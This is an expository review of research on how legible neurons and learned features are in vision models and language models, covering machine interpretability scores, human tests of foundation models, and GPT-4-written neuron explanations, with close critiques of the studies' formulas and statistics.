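| Terrier | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
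| Soup | 0.22 | 0.40 | −0.18 |

The gap is 0.30 − (−0.18) = 0.48. Dividing it by 0.16 gives 3, and σ(3) is about 0.95, so the predicted probability that a person chooses the terrier is about 95%.

The published formula multiplies by α instead of dividing, which is almost certainly a mistake. Multiplication would give only 0.52 in this example, and no score could exceed 0.65, because differences between cosines can add up to at most 4 and σ(4 × 0.16) is 0.65. But Zimmermann and colleagues report averages of 0.80 to 0.91 for whole networks and 0.99 for the clearest units. With division, scores of 0.80 and 0.91 require gaps of 0.22 and 0.37, which are plausible. The same multiplication appears in the preprint and the workshop version, both titled *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*.

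The researchers fitted only the constant α to human data. They chose it using 5% of the units that people had judged in the 2023 study, so that the machine scores would cover roughly the same range as the human ones. Scoring every unit in a network took, on average, less than an hour on one graphics card. The researchers estimate that testing all 835 networks with people would have cost more than a billion dollars.

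### Agreement with people

Zimmermann and colleagues compared the MIS with the human answers from 2023. The correlation was 0.98 across networks and 0.80 across individual units. Each unit's human score comes from about 30 responses, so a unit that people really understand 80% of the time could easily score 73% or 87% by chance. The researchers simulated this noise and estimated that it limits the correlation across units to about 0.82, so 0.80 is close to the best possible.

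The 0.98 correlation is less impressive than it looks. It comes from 14 test conditions, because the 2023 study tested two of its nine networks in several settings. These apparently include the versions with harder queries, on which people did much worse. Most of the nine networks scored close to 80% on the standard task, so including the harder versions would widen the range of scores and make a high correlation easier to get. Two older similarity measures, LPIPS and DISTS, did just as well as DreamSim across the 14 conditions, but their correlations across single units were only about 0.5 and 0.7, so a measure can evidently reach 0.98 while judging individual units rather badly.

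A new experiment provides stronger support. In GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, the researchers picked the 42 untested units with the highest MIS and the 42 with the lowest. The high-MIS units had an average MIS of 0.99 in both networks, and the low-MIS units averaged 0.63 in GoogLeNet and 0.59 in ResNet-50. The researchers then gave 236 people the forced-choice task. People's scores were close to the predictions, significantly higher for the high-MIS units than for randomly chosen ones and significantly lower for the low-MIS units. The correlation between MIS and people's scores across these units was 0.85, although choosing only extreme cases raises the correlation here too.

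The MIS is therefore a good substitute for human participants on networks like the nine in the 2023 study. The 835 networks also include designs that people never judged, such as ResMLP, which processes patches of an image without convolution or attention.

### Weaknesses inherited from the human task

An accurate copy of the forced-choice task also has the task's faults. For example, Colin and colleagues found that people can beat chance by ruling out wrong answers.

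The formula for the MIS rewards this strategy. Its terms can be regrouped as follows:

Δ⁺ − Δ⁻ = [s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁺)] + [s(q⁻, E⁻) − s(q⁺, E⁻)]

The first bracket measures how well the strong references separate the two queries, and the second measures how well the weak references do. The two brackets count equally. In the dog example, they are 0.33 and 0.15. If the strong references were a jumble that resembled the terrier and the soup equally, the first bracket would be zero, but the second alone would still give a score of 0.72. Zimmermann and colleagues did not measure how much exclusion contributes to each network's score, so unequal baselines could affect their ranking as well as the human one.

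Polysemantic units can also score well. Suppose half of the strong references show dogs and half show cars, and the terrier's similarity is 0.55 to the dogs and 0.25 to the cars. Its average similarity to the strong references drops from 0.55 to about 0.40. If the other numbers stay the same, the unit's score falls only from 0.95 to 0.89, which is still near the top of the range for network averages. Mixed meanings lower the MIS, but a high score is weak evidence that a unit has only one meaning.

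The standard MIS also uses only the most and least activating images. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduces a score without this restriction. It measures how similar images are to one another, giving more weight to pairs in which both images activate the neuron strongly, and needs no weakly activating reference images. The scores agreed well with the judgments of 71 people, who answered 1,000 questions about which neuron's images looked more alike.

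The machine score carries a further risk because it uses neural networks to evaluate other neural networks. DreamSim might rate images as similar because of features that the tested network also detects but people do not. This is a minor concern for the networks that people have judged, since the score agrees strongly with their answers, but it matters more when researchers apply the score beyond those networks. For a test on a language model, *Complete or Sparse* (2026) measured the similarity of texts with a separate model, GPT-2-small, to avoid this circularity.

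### Results for 70 million units

Zimmermann and colleagues computed the MIS for more than 70 million units. Almost all the networks came from timm, a public library of image models, and all had at least some training on ImageNet. The network averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest.

The clearest units scored around 0.95 in every network. The averages differed mainly because some networks had more low-scoring units. In most networks, the scores formed a single peak with a tail of low values. In those with the most varied scores, a second group of units scored just above 0.5, where a person would be close to guessing. ResMLP networks were among the most extreme examples.

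As a rough calculation, if readable units average 0.90 and unreadable ones 0.52, a network in which 26% of the units are unreadable will average 0.80. This matters for auditing a network neuron by neuron, because two networks whose best units look equally clear can differ greatly in how much remains unexplained.

More accurate networks tended to have lower scores. The paper's text gives the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between MIS and ImageNet accuracy as −0.5 and the rank correlation as −0.55, while its figure shows −0.54 and −0.59. The paper does not explain the mismatch, but either way accuracy accounts for between 25% and 30% of the variation in MIS. In 2017, by contrast, Bau and colleagues found that networks with more object detectors were better at recognising human actions in photographs. However, they counted concepts rather than averaging over units, and their networks fell into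 two clusters according to whether they had learned from human labels.

Some networks do much better than the correlation would predict. Zimmermann and colleagues list the networks that no other network beats on both accuracy and legibility, and the table shows six of them.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Average MIS |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 69.2% | 0.908 |
| ResNet-34 | 73.0% | 0.904 |
| ResNet-50 with group normalization | 81.2% | 0.901 |
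| EVA-02 small | 85.7% | 0.890 |
| ViT-B with 8-pixel patches | 85.8% | 0.871 |
| CAFormer-B36 | 88.1% | 0.864 |

The table leaves out two networks whose published scores look like misprints, because one (0.985) is above the highest average in the study and the other (0.39) is below chance. The ResNet-50 with group normalization is 12 percentage points more accurate than GoogLeNet, but its MIS is only 0.007 lower. Accuracy can therefore reach at least that level without a large loss of legibility. The three most accurate networks in the table score lower, but they also use attention layers and were trained on a larger version of ImageNet.

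### What the comparison can show about size

Networks of the same size can differ in accuracy. The 835 networks include at least 18 versions of the plain ResNet-50, which share an architecture and size but differ in training and accuracy. Larger networks in the set also tend to be newer, with different kinds of layers and more training data, and each of these could affect legibility. Convolutional layers scored slightly higher than the batch normalization layers used in older designs, which scored higher than the layer normalization layers common in newer ones. A network's average score therefore depends partly on its mix of layers.

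The networks are also not independent, because many belong to the same few families. A quirk of one family can therefore appear dozens of times and influence the correlation. Adding more networks makes the correlation more precise but doesn't remove this problem.

Still, the comparison is strong evidence that neurons do not become easier to read as vision models improve. Larger networks are usually more accurate, so if size made neurons much clearer, something else about the better networks would have to cancel the benefit. That is possible, but GoogLeNet is a small network and ranks first, so it is hard to argue that having fewer neurons makes them much harder to read. GoogLeNet's lead also no longer depends on a small sample of its units.

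As in the human test, there was no clear difference between ResNet-50 and the wider WideResNet-50. WideResNet-50 ranked below ResNet-50 on the standard MIS, but above it when Zimmermann and colleagues used less extreme queries, from the 98th and 2nd percentiles of each unit's activations.

A better test would compare the ResNets in the same set, which have 18, 34, 50, 101 or 152 layers. Each depth was trained with the same three recipes, called A1, A2 and A3, so comparing depths within a recipe would vary size while keeping the training and most of the design fixed. The paper does not report that comparison.

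### Wider layers and later layers

If neurons become polysemantic because a layer has too few of them, wider layers should be easier to read. Zimmermann and colleagues tested this by comparing each layer's MIS with its width relative to other layers in the same network. They sorted the layers into five groups by relative width and averaged the scores in each group. The correlation between relative width and the group averages was 0.94 for convolutional and linear layers and 0.41 for batch normalization layers.

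These figures exaggerate the effect of width because averaging removes most of the differences between individual layers. Without the grouping, the correlations fall to 0.26 and 0.06. Even for convolutional and linear layers, relative width then accounts for only about 7% of the variation. The effect may come from depth rather than width, since convolutional networks usually have more channels in later layers, and later layers also tend to score higher. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge this possible confound but take the result as a hint that widening layers, rather than adding more of them, could make networks easier to read. The hint is weak because comparing layers within a network does not show what happens when the whole network gets wider.

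MIS was high in the earliest layers, fell over the first fifth of the network, rose steadily through most of the rest and dropped again in the last tenth. For convolutional and linear layers, the correlation between depth and MIS was 0.85 when the researchers averaged layers into 30 groups by depth, and 0.38 without grouping. Layers with group normalization showed no trend.

The rise is surprising, because in InceptionV1 polysemantic neurons are more common in later layers. The MIS may rise because units in later layers often respond to whole objects, which are easy to match between photographs even when a unit responds to two or three kinds of object. Early units may respond to a single texture or an edge at a particular angle, which can be hard to notice in a busy photograph. If so, the MIS partly measures how visible a feature is, and a network's score could rise or fall when the features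 it represents change, even if each unit has the same number of meanings as before.

### How legibility changes during training

The study's best-controlled evidence about scale concerns the amount of training. Zimmermann and colleagues trained one ResNet-50 for 100 epochs, or full passes through ImageNet's training images, and computed its MIS after each epoch. The architecture, size and data stayed the same.

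Before training, the average MIS was already above chance. With random weights, the units depended heavily on colour, so the images that activated them most strongly looked alike. The score jumped to about 0.93 after the first epoch, mainly because later layers became much clearer. Early layers did not improve. The score then declined over the remaining 99 epochs while accuracy kept rising.

Bau and colleagues had seen a similarly early start in AlexNet, where detectors for objects and object parts began to appear after about 10,000 training steps. At 256 images per step, that is roughly one pass through the dataset. Readable units can evidently form long before a network finishes learning its task.

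Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that a network first learns simple features that help a little with many images, such as the colour blue, which makes a fish more likely. Later training replaces these features with complex ones that improve accuracy but are harder for people to recognise. They looked at some of the units whose scores had fallen most. The images that activated these units most strongly showed obvious visual features after the first epoch and less obvious ones at the end of training.

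This explanation does not require superposition. At the end of training, a unit could still have one meaning that people find hard to see, or it could have taken on several as the network learned more features than it had neurons. The MIS would fall in both cases, so the training curve cannot be used to distinguish them. The curve also comes from a single training run of one network, and other architectures or training recipes might behave differently. But it does show that legibility can decline when only the amount of training increases, which the comparison of 835 finished networks could not establish.

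## Human tests of vision foundation models

The comparisons so far scored networks one neuron at a time, which may understate how clear the features are in networks that use more superposition. If two networks have equally clear features, people will find single neurons harder to read in the network that spreads each feature over more neurons. If larger networks rely more on superposition, they could have clearer features than smaller ones despite the flat trend in the 2023 study.

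Researchers can check this by looking for the directions in activation space that represent features and asking people to read those instead of neurons. The results support part of the objection, and they also show that several foundation models (models pretrained on broad data for many later uses) have features harder to read than those of an ordinary classifier of the same size.

### Neurons compared with learned directions

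Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, first released as *Local vs distributed representations* (2024), compared the two kinds of unit in ResNet-50 and VGG-16. For ResNet-50, they started from 80 units that Zimmermann and colleagues had used in 2023. They collected the 300 images that activated each neuron most and used a method called CRAFT to break down the whole layer's activations on those images into recurring patterns. CRAFT puts the activations in a matrix A, with one row per input, and looks for two smaller matrices without negative entries such that

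A ≈ UVᵀ.

Each column of V is a direction in activation space, and the matching column of U gives that direction's strength on each input. Because no entry is negative, directions can add up but not cancel out, which tends to leave only a few active on any input. The researchers chose the direction that was most often the strongest and tested it against the original neuron. If the neuron responds to cats and cars, the chosen direction might respond only to cats.

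Participants did the forced-choice task with either neurons or directions. About 130 people completed each experiment, and the averages in the table are uncertain by about ±1.5 percentage points.

| Network and version of the task | Neurons | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50, matched categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG-16, matched categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

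The matched version makes it harder to succeed by exclusion. The researchers searched the 400 least activating images for ones from the same ImageNet categories as the strong references, and moved to broader categories if they found too few. With matching, the advantage of directions in ResNet-50 grew from about 5 points to 9, so easier exclusion is unlikely to explain that advantage. But after looking through the trials, the researchers thought the matching had only partly solved the problem.

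A direction could also be easy to read but have little effect on the network's output. To test this, they set each direction or neuron to zero and measured how much the network's score for the relevant category fell. Zeroing directions lowered the score about as much as zeroing neurons in ResNet-50, and slightly more in VGG-16. The 2024 version had concluded that networks rely significantly more on directions than on neurons, but the revised results for ResNet-50 do not support that.

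*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that AlexNet's principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most, were easier to interpret than its neurons and gave a more accurate picture of what the network does. A layer cannot have more principal components than neurons, so directions can be easier to read than neurons without outnumbering them. Bau and colleagues had found that randomly rotating AlexNet's activations made them much less readable, so neurons seem to be easier to read than arbitrary directions but harder to read than well-chosen ones.

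### How the choice of unit changes a ranking

ResNet-50 and VGG-16 were about equally readable when people judged their neurons, but ResNet-50 scored 3.6 points higher when people judged learned directions. VGG-16 had the higher machine score, at 0.893 compared with 0.874 for ResNet-50.

The revised version of *Local vs distributed representations* attributes the change to superposition. The researchers measured how closely each direction aligns with a single neuron, where 1 means exact alignment. The average was 0.40 for ResNet-50 and 0.45 for VGG-16, so ResNet-50's directions are spread over more neurons. Testing its neurons individually may therefore underestimate how readable the network is.

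This supports the objection only modestly. The measure shows how widely patterns are spread over neurons, but a network could spread them widely without storing more features than it has neurons. ResNet-50's lead is also less certain than the reported p-value of 0.016 suggests, because that value is for a one-sided test and the usual two-sided value would be about 0.03. The experiment also tested only one direction for each neuron, so people who understood the cat direction might still know nothing about the cars.

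ResNet-50, which did better with learned directions, is newer and more accurate than VGG-16 but has fewer parameters, about 26 million compared with about 138 million. The result therefore does not show that larger networks have been underrated. A comparison of two networks cannot show whether superposition increases with size, but this one does show that a ranking based on neurons can change when people judge learned directions instead.

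Directions from later layers were easier to read in both networks, with correlations of 0.35 and 0.38 between depth and human scores. The correlations for neurons were weaker, at 0.09 and 0.24, and neither was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Later layers may therefore contain clearer patterns that their neurons mix together.

### Six vision transformers and a shared set of images

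In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to compare six vision transformers. ViT-S and the larger ViT-B are supervised, meaning they learned from images labelled by category. The other four are foundation models the same size as ViT-B. DINOv2 and DINOv3, from Meta, learned from images alone, while CLIP and SigLIP learned to match images with text.

The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the patch activations from each network's last layer, using ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. Each autoencoder's dictionary had ten features for every dimension of the layer, or 3,840 for ViT-S and 7,680 for the others. For each patch, the autoencoder set all but the 38 strongest features to zero.

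A fair comparison also needs features that play similar roles in each network. Colin and colleagues grouped ImageNet's 1,000 categories into 559 broader classes, picked one image from each, and used the same images for every network. They trained a simple classifier on each network's output and found the three features that contributed most to its decision on each image. To estimate a feature's contribution, they multiplied its activation by the rate at which the classifier's score changed with that activation. They excluded features active on more than 10% of patches. This gave 1,677 trials per network. Some features were important for several images, so the number of different features ranged from 545 to 1,305 across networks.

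Choosing features this way makes the test relevant to classification, but it may favour the supervised networks. ImageNet supplied the images, the examples and the categories used to decide which features were important, and supervised networks are trained to sort images into such categories. A foundation model might have clear features for judging depth or counting objects, but the test would rarely include them.

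### Pointing to a feature and describing it

In both tasks, participants saw a feature visualization, nine real images that activated the feature strongly, and a heatmap of where the feature was active in each image. The heatmaps came from RISE, a method that hides random parts of an image and records how the activation changes.

In the first task, participants saw a new image and clicked where they expected the feature to be. The researchers call the score on this task localizability. In the second task, which measured what they call semanticity, participants wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses (4,470 descriptions and the rest clicks) from 377 people who passed the quality checks.

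The score for a click depends on the heatmap value at that point. Let p be the share of pixels with a value no higher than the one clicked, and let m be the same share for the heatmap's average value. The score s is

s = 0.5 × p/m, if p is below m

s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m)/(1 − m), otherwise.

A click on the highest value scores 1, and a click on a point with average activation scores 0.5. Suppose a feature is active in one small area, so 80% of pixels are below the average activation. A click at the 95th percentile then scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15/0.20, or about 0.88, and a click at the 40th percentile scores 0.25.

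Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as chance, but random clicks do not score 0.5 on average for every feature. If every pixel is equally likely to be clicked, the expected score is 0.75 − 0.5m, where m is the fraction of pixels below the average. This is 0.5 when m is 0.5, but only 0.35 in the example above. Random clicking therefore scores lower on features that are active in a small area, so this flaw cannot explain why people did better on those features.

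People do not click at random, and someone who always clicks on the main object might do well without understanding the feature. The instructions warned that the features were not necessarily about the main object, but the test used features that were important for classifying the image, and these are probably often on that object. The researchers had exposed a similar problem in the forced-choice task by making the reference images uninformative, but they report no such control for clicking. If supervised networks' features are more often on the main object, part of these networks' lead could come from people clicking there by default.

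The researchers scored the descriptions for plausibility and agreement. They measured plausibility by using CLIP to compare each description with small crops around the feature's strongest activation in the nine example images. Scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.35, and descriptions paired with images of other features averaged 0.19. They measured agreement by comparing different people's descriptions of the same feature, using a language model that represents sentences as vectors. Low agreement helps detect ambiguous features, since people who see different things in the same examples will write different descriptions.

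### Foundation models scored below ViT-B

ViT-B scored higher than all four foundation models of its size on localizability, plausibility and agreement. The table gives the median scores on these three measures and the average confidence.

| Network | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
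| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

The plausibility scores are close together, but they differ more when measured from the chance level of 0.19. ViT-B scores 0.083 above chance and SigLIP 0.063, about a quarter less. The three measures also gave similar rankings, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.84 between them. Pointing and writing are quite different tasks, so the ranking is unlikely to come only from how the researchers scored clicks.

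DINOv2 had the highest confidence ratings but the lowest localizability and agreement. People felt they understood its features, but often pointed to the wrong place and described the features differently. Researchers who judge whether a feature is clear by looking through examples could also overestimate how well they understand it.

The size of ViT-B's lead depends on how researchers make the heatmaps. When Colin and colleagues rescored the same clicks with heatmaps from a second method, HSIC, ViT-B got 73.8, DINOv3 72.4 and CLIP 72.2. ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S fell below both DINOv3 and CLIP, to 69.2. DINOv2 and SigLIP remained well behind, at 64.9 and 57.8, so the evidence that they are less legible is stronger than the evidence about DINOv3 and CLIP, at least for pointing.

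To check whether the autoencoders had also affected the ranking, the researchers trained a second autoencoder for each network from a different random start and kept only the features that appeared in both. No network's localizability changed by more than about 3 points, and both supervised networks stayed ahead of all four foundation models.

The variation that the autoencoders missed may also have affected the comparison, and this is harder to rule out. They reproduced about 90% of the variation in SigLIP's activations but only about 72% in ViT-B's. Colin and colleagues point out that poor reconstruction cannot explain the foundation models' low scores, because those models' activations were reconstructed better. However, people judged a smaller part of what ViT-B represents. If the missing part is harder to read, the comparison overstates ViT-B's readability.

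### Features confined to a small area are easier to read

The best predictor of legibility was locality, which is how far a feature's activation is concentrated in a small part of the image. For a heatmap x with n pixels, the researchers measured it as

H = (√n − ‖x‖₁/‖x‖₂)/(√n − 1).

Here ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the pixel values and ‖x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. H is 0 when all pixels are equally active and 1 when only one is active. Across the six networks, average locality had a correlation of 0.91 with localizability, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement.

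This makes sense, because people can point to and name a dog's ear, but when a feature is active across half the image, they have to guess what that area has in common. The small crops used to score descriptions might also have favoured local features, but using whole images made little difference to the plausibility scores.

H does not measure whether active pixels are adjacent, so the researchers also checked how well the heatmaps compress as image files, because scattered activity compresses less well. The correlations went in the expected direction, but only the one with agreement was significant.

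Locality may also link legibility to training length. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that after 200,000 training steps, the patches that the network represented as similar to a given patch were mostly relevant and close together. By 600,000 steps, the network also represented many irrelevant patches as similar, although performance on whole-image tasks kept improving. To counter this, the developers added a training objective called Gram anchoring, which keeps the similarities between patches close to those in an earlier version of the network.

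DINOv3's features were easier to locate than DINOv2's, which fits the idea that encouraging locality helps. But the two models also differ in their data and other parts of their training. The effect of Gram anchoring may also depend on model size. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that one variant made a ViT-B better at matching corresponding patches in different views of a scene, but did not do so consistently in the larger ViT-L.

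If features generally become less local during long training, they could also become harder to read. This would fit the ResNet-50 whose machine score fell after its first pass through ImageNet. The evidence is indirect because similarity between patches differs from the locality of a dictionary feature, and DINOv3 includes no test of how well people can read the model's features at different stages of training.

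### Similarity to human judgments

Colin and colleagues also tested whether features are easier to read in networks that judge similarity as people do. For the human data, people picked the odd one out of three images. Coarse comparisons involve broad categories, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass, while fine ones involve details, such as the differences between two species of butterfly. *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre) gives each network's agreement with people and its ImageNet accuracy.

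| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Agreement on fine comparisons | Agreement on coarse comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 78.2% | 85.2% | 47.5% |
| ViT-B | 78.9% | 83.9% | 50.6% |
| DINOv2 | 84.0% | 86.8% | 41.9% |
| DINOv3 | 83.9% | 87.8% | 43.3% |
| CLIP | 78.2% | 83.5% | 50.7% |
| SigLIP | 80.0% | 85.1% | 40.8% |

Agreement on coarse comparisons correlated with localizability at 0.84 and with each of the description scores at 0.85. On a second dataset, which has both coarse and fine comparisons, the correlations for coarse ones were between 0.60 and 0.71 and were not significant. Agreement on fine comparisons did not correlate significantly with legibility on either dataset. Those correlations ranged from −0.47 to −0.33 for the comparisons in the table and from −0.06 to 0.26 for the second dataset. The researchers concluded that people find a network's features easier to understand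 when it organises the world into roughly the same broad categories that they do.

The six networks in the main study differ by only about 4 points on fine comparisons, which leaves little room to detect any benefit from training on such comparisons. *Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026) tested for this benefit directly, using a version of DINOv2 that other researchers had trained further on human judgments about fine similarity. Its agreement with those judgments rose from 86.8% to 95.5%, and its localizability rose from 71.2 to 86.8. The gain in localizability is slightly larger than the whole spread between the six networks.

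This is the best evidence here that training can change legibility while size stays the same, since both versions of DINOv2 have the same architecture. The retrained version's features were more local, which fits the earlier correlation, but they also looked less visually rich. Retraining improved legibility but lowered ImageNet accuracy from 84% to 77%.

### Are capability and legibility unrelated?

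Colin and colleagues conclude that a network's performance is a poor predictor of whether people can interpret its features. They found no significant correlation between how interpretable the features were and how well the networks did at classifying ImageNet images, segmentation (labelling every pixel with a category), or grouping patches that belong to the same object.

| Performance measure | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement |
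|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | −0.48 | −0.60 | −0.48 |
| Segmentation | −0.54 | −0.77 | −0.69 |
| Grouping | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.12 |

With six networks, a correlation must be above about 0.81 or below about −0.81 to be significant at the 5% level. The correlation of −0.48 between classification and localizability has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.93 to 0.54, so the data are compatible with a severe trade-off, no relationship, or a moderate benefit. All six correlations for classification and segmentation are negative, but they come from the same six networks, so they are not six independent pieces of evidence.

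The paper labels its correlations as Spearman correlations, which use only the order of the networks. But for accuracy and coarse similarity, only Pearson correlations, which also use the distances between scores, reproduce the reported localizability figures from the published scores. The rank correlations with localizability are about −0.75 for accuracy and 0.77 for coarse similarity. Higher accuracy therefore predicts lower localizability almost as well as agreement with people on coarse comparisons predicts higher localizability. Neither correlation is statistically significant, because with six networks a rank correlation would have to be about 0.89 or stronger in either direction.

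The contrast between an irrelevant factor and an important one therefore depends heavily on the method. The researchers also tested more than 30 correlations on these six networks, so one or two would probably be significant by chance. Locality's correlation of 0.99 with plausibility is strong enough to make chance an unlikely explanation, but the result for coarse similarity may not be. Colin and colleagues wrote in an earlier abstract that locality and coarse similarity can close the gap between foundation models and supervised ones, but later softened this to "might".

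A moderate trade-off between accuracy and legibility seems more likely than no relationship. Among the 835 networks with machine scores, more accurate networks also tended to be less legible (correlation about −0.5), and the retrained DINOv2 became more legible as it lost accuracy. The trade-off is not strict, because DINOv3 matches DINOv2's accuracy and scored about 9 points higher on localizability in the main study. However, the smaller study with the retrained network found no significant difference between DINOv3 and DINOv2.

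### Training and size

The five networks that people judged are all the same size, so the gap between ViT-B and the foundation models must come from a difference in training, not parameter count. Since the gap appears both in models that learned from captions and in models that learned from images alone, Colin and colleagues attribute it to foundation-style pretraining in general. They suggest that such models may develop "superhuman" features, useful for the task but hard for people to understand. This resembles Olah's prediction that concepts would eventually become alien. Diffuse features that mix an object with its surroundings are a simpler explanation, and the locality results support it more directly.

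The study cannot separate the effect of the training objective from that of the amount of data. Foundation models usually learn from far more images than supervised classifiers do, so the gap could reflect harm from the extra data, the objective, or both. Separating these effects would require training networks of the same size with the same objective on different amounts of data.

Even the matching for size is incomplete. According to *UltraBench 2* (2026), the ViT-B version of DINOv3 has 86 million parameters, but its developers trained it to imitate a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned from 1.689 billion images. A small network trained this way may inherit some features from a model about 80 times its size.

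Only ViT-S and ViT-B differ in size but were trained similarly. People located features more accurately in ViT-B, the larger network, which scored 5.7 points higher on localizability and 4.6 points higher with the second heatmap method. Agreement was also somewhat higher for ViT-B (0.519 against 0.493), but the plausibility of people's descriptions was essentially the same.

This is slight evidence in favour of size, whereas the comparison of ResNet-50 with WideResNet-50 showed no improvement. But it comes from one pair of networks, both small by current standards. ViT-B's last layer is twice as wide as ViT-S's, so its dictionary also had twice as many entries, which could have made the features more specific and easier to locate. People judged only dictionary features, so the comparison doesn't show whether ViT-B's neurons are any clearer. Colin and colleagues leave open whether the gap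 between supervised and foundation models would persist or reverse at larger sizes.

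## Automated explanations of neurons in language models

The steepest reported decline in neuron readability with model size comes from language models. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write a short explanation of what each neuron in a smaller model responds to. They then measured how well the explanation predicted the neuron's activations. Most explanations predicted them poorly, and scores were lower for neurons in larger models.

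This test is harder than the forced-choice task for vision models. In that task, a person can often choose the right image with only a rough idea of what the unit responds to. Here, one model must describe what a neuron responds to, and another must use that description to predict the neuron's activation on every token. Low scores therefore don't show that neurons are harder to read in language models than in vision models.

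### Explain, simulate and score

The method uses three models. The subject model contains the neurons to be explained, the explainer writes the explanations, and the simulator uses them to predict the neurons' activations. In the main experiment, the subject was GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-4 was both explainer and simulator.

The researchers ran a large collection of text through the subject model and recorded each neuron's activation on every token. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) report in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* that the researchers used 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each and gave GPT-4 the five that contained a neuron's highest activations. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) give the figures as 50,000 excerpts and the top 20 in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes on the method. Each excerpt was formatted as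 a list, with one token per line followed by its activation on a scale from 0 to 10, and GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. Explanations were better when GPT-4 was given strongly activating excerpts rather than random ones.

Next, GPT-4 received the explanation and some new text, without the real activations. For each token, it gave a probability to every whole number from 0 to 10, and the simulated activation was the average of those numbers weighted by their probabilities. For instance, if it gave 60% to 9 and 40% to 4, the simulated activation was 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.

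The explanation score is the correlation between the real activations a and the simulated ones s:

r = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(s − s̄)²)

Here ā and s̄ are the averages over all tokens. A score of 1 means the two sets of activations rise and fall exactly in step, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

Suppose a neuron responds to Canadian places and to ice hockey, and the new text is "The goalie moved from Toronto to Boston yesterday". The activations in this table are invented.

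| | The | goalie | moved | from | Toronto | to | Boston | yesterday | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activations | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | |
| Simulated from "place names" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Simulated from "Canada" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Simulated from "Canada and ice hockey" | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |

For "Canada", the real activations average 2 and the simulated ones average 1.5. The numerator is 65 and the two sums in the denominator are 86 and 68, so the score is 65/√(86 × 68), or about 0.85. The explanation misses the neuron's second meaning but still scores well because it gets the strongest token right. Halving every simulated activation would not change the score, because it doesn't depend on overall scale.

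### Which text to score on

A score depends heavily on the text used for the comparison. The random-only score uses random excerpts, which show how well the explanation works on ordinary text. However, most neurons activate rarely. If a neuron fires on one token in 10,000, five random 64-token excerpts have only about a 3% chance of including a firing, and without one there is almost nothing to predict.

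Bills and colleagues calculate the top-and-random score on a mix of excerpts that activate the neuron strongly and random excerpts. The strong excerpts ensure there is something to predict, and the random ones penalise explanations so broad that they predict activity everywhere. The researchers also considered polysemantic neurons, for which a short explanation may not cover everything the neuron does but might still describe its strongest behaviour. Top-and-random scores are generally higher, although they reveal less about the weaker activations that make up most of a neuron's activity.

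Correlation doesn't show whether an explanation captures what matters to the subject model. To check this, Bills and colleagues also replaced a neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measured how much the subject model's predictions of the next token changed. They compared this change with the change from fixing the neuron at its average activation:

ablation score = 1 − (change with simulated activations) / (change with the average activation)

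A perfect simulation scores 1, and one no better than a constant scores 0. The researchers measured change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Because this takes a lot of compute, they mostly used correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute. They also confirmed that people tended to prefer higher-scoring explanations.

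### Most neurons in GPT-2 XL scored poorly

GPT-2 XL has 48 layers with 6,400 MLP neurons each, or 307,200 in all. Just over 1,000 had explanations that scored at least 0.8, or about one in 300. The score is a correlation, and its square is the share of variation the explanation accounts for, so a score of 0.8 corresponds to 64%. Even at a lower cut-off of half the variation, GPT-4's explanations exceeded it for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%, according to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum.

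The average score was 0.151. An explanation with that score accounts for only about 2% of the variation in a neuron's activations. OpenAI added that most of the well-explained neurons were "not very interesting", and that GPT-4 could not explain well many of the neurons its researchers did find interesting.

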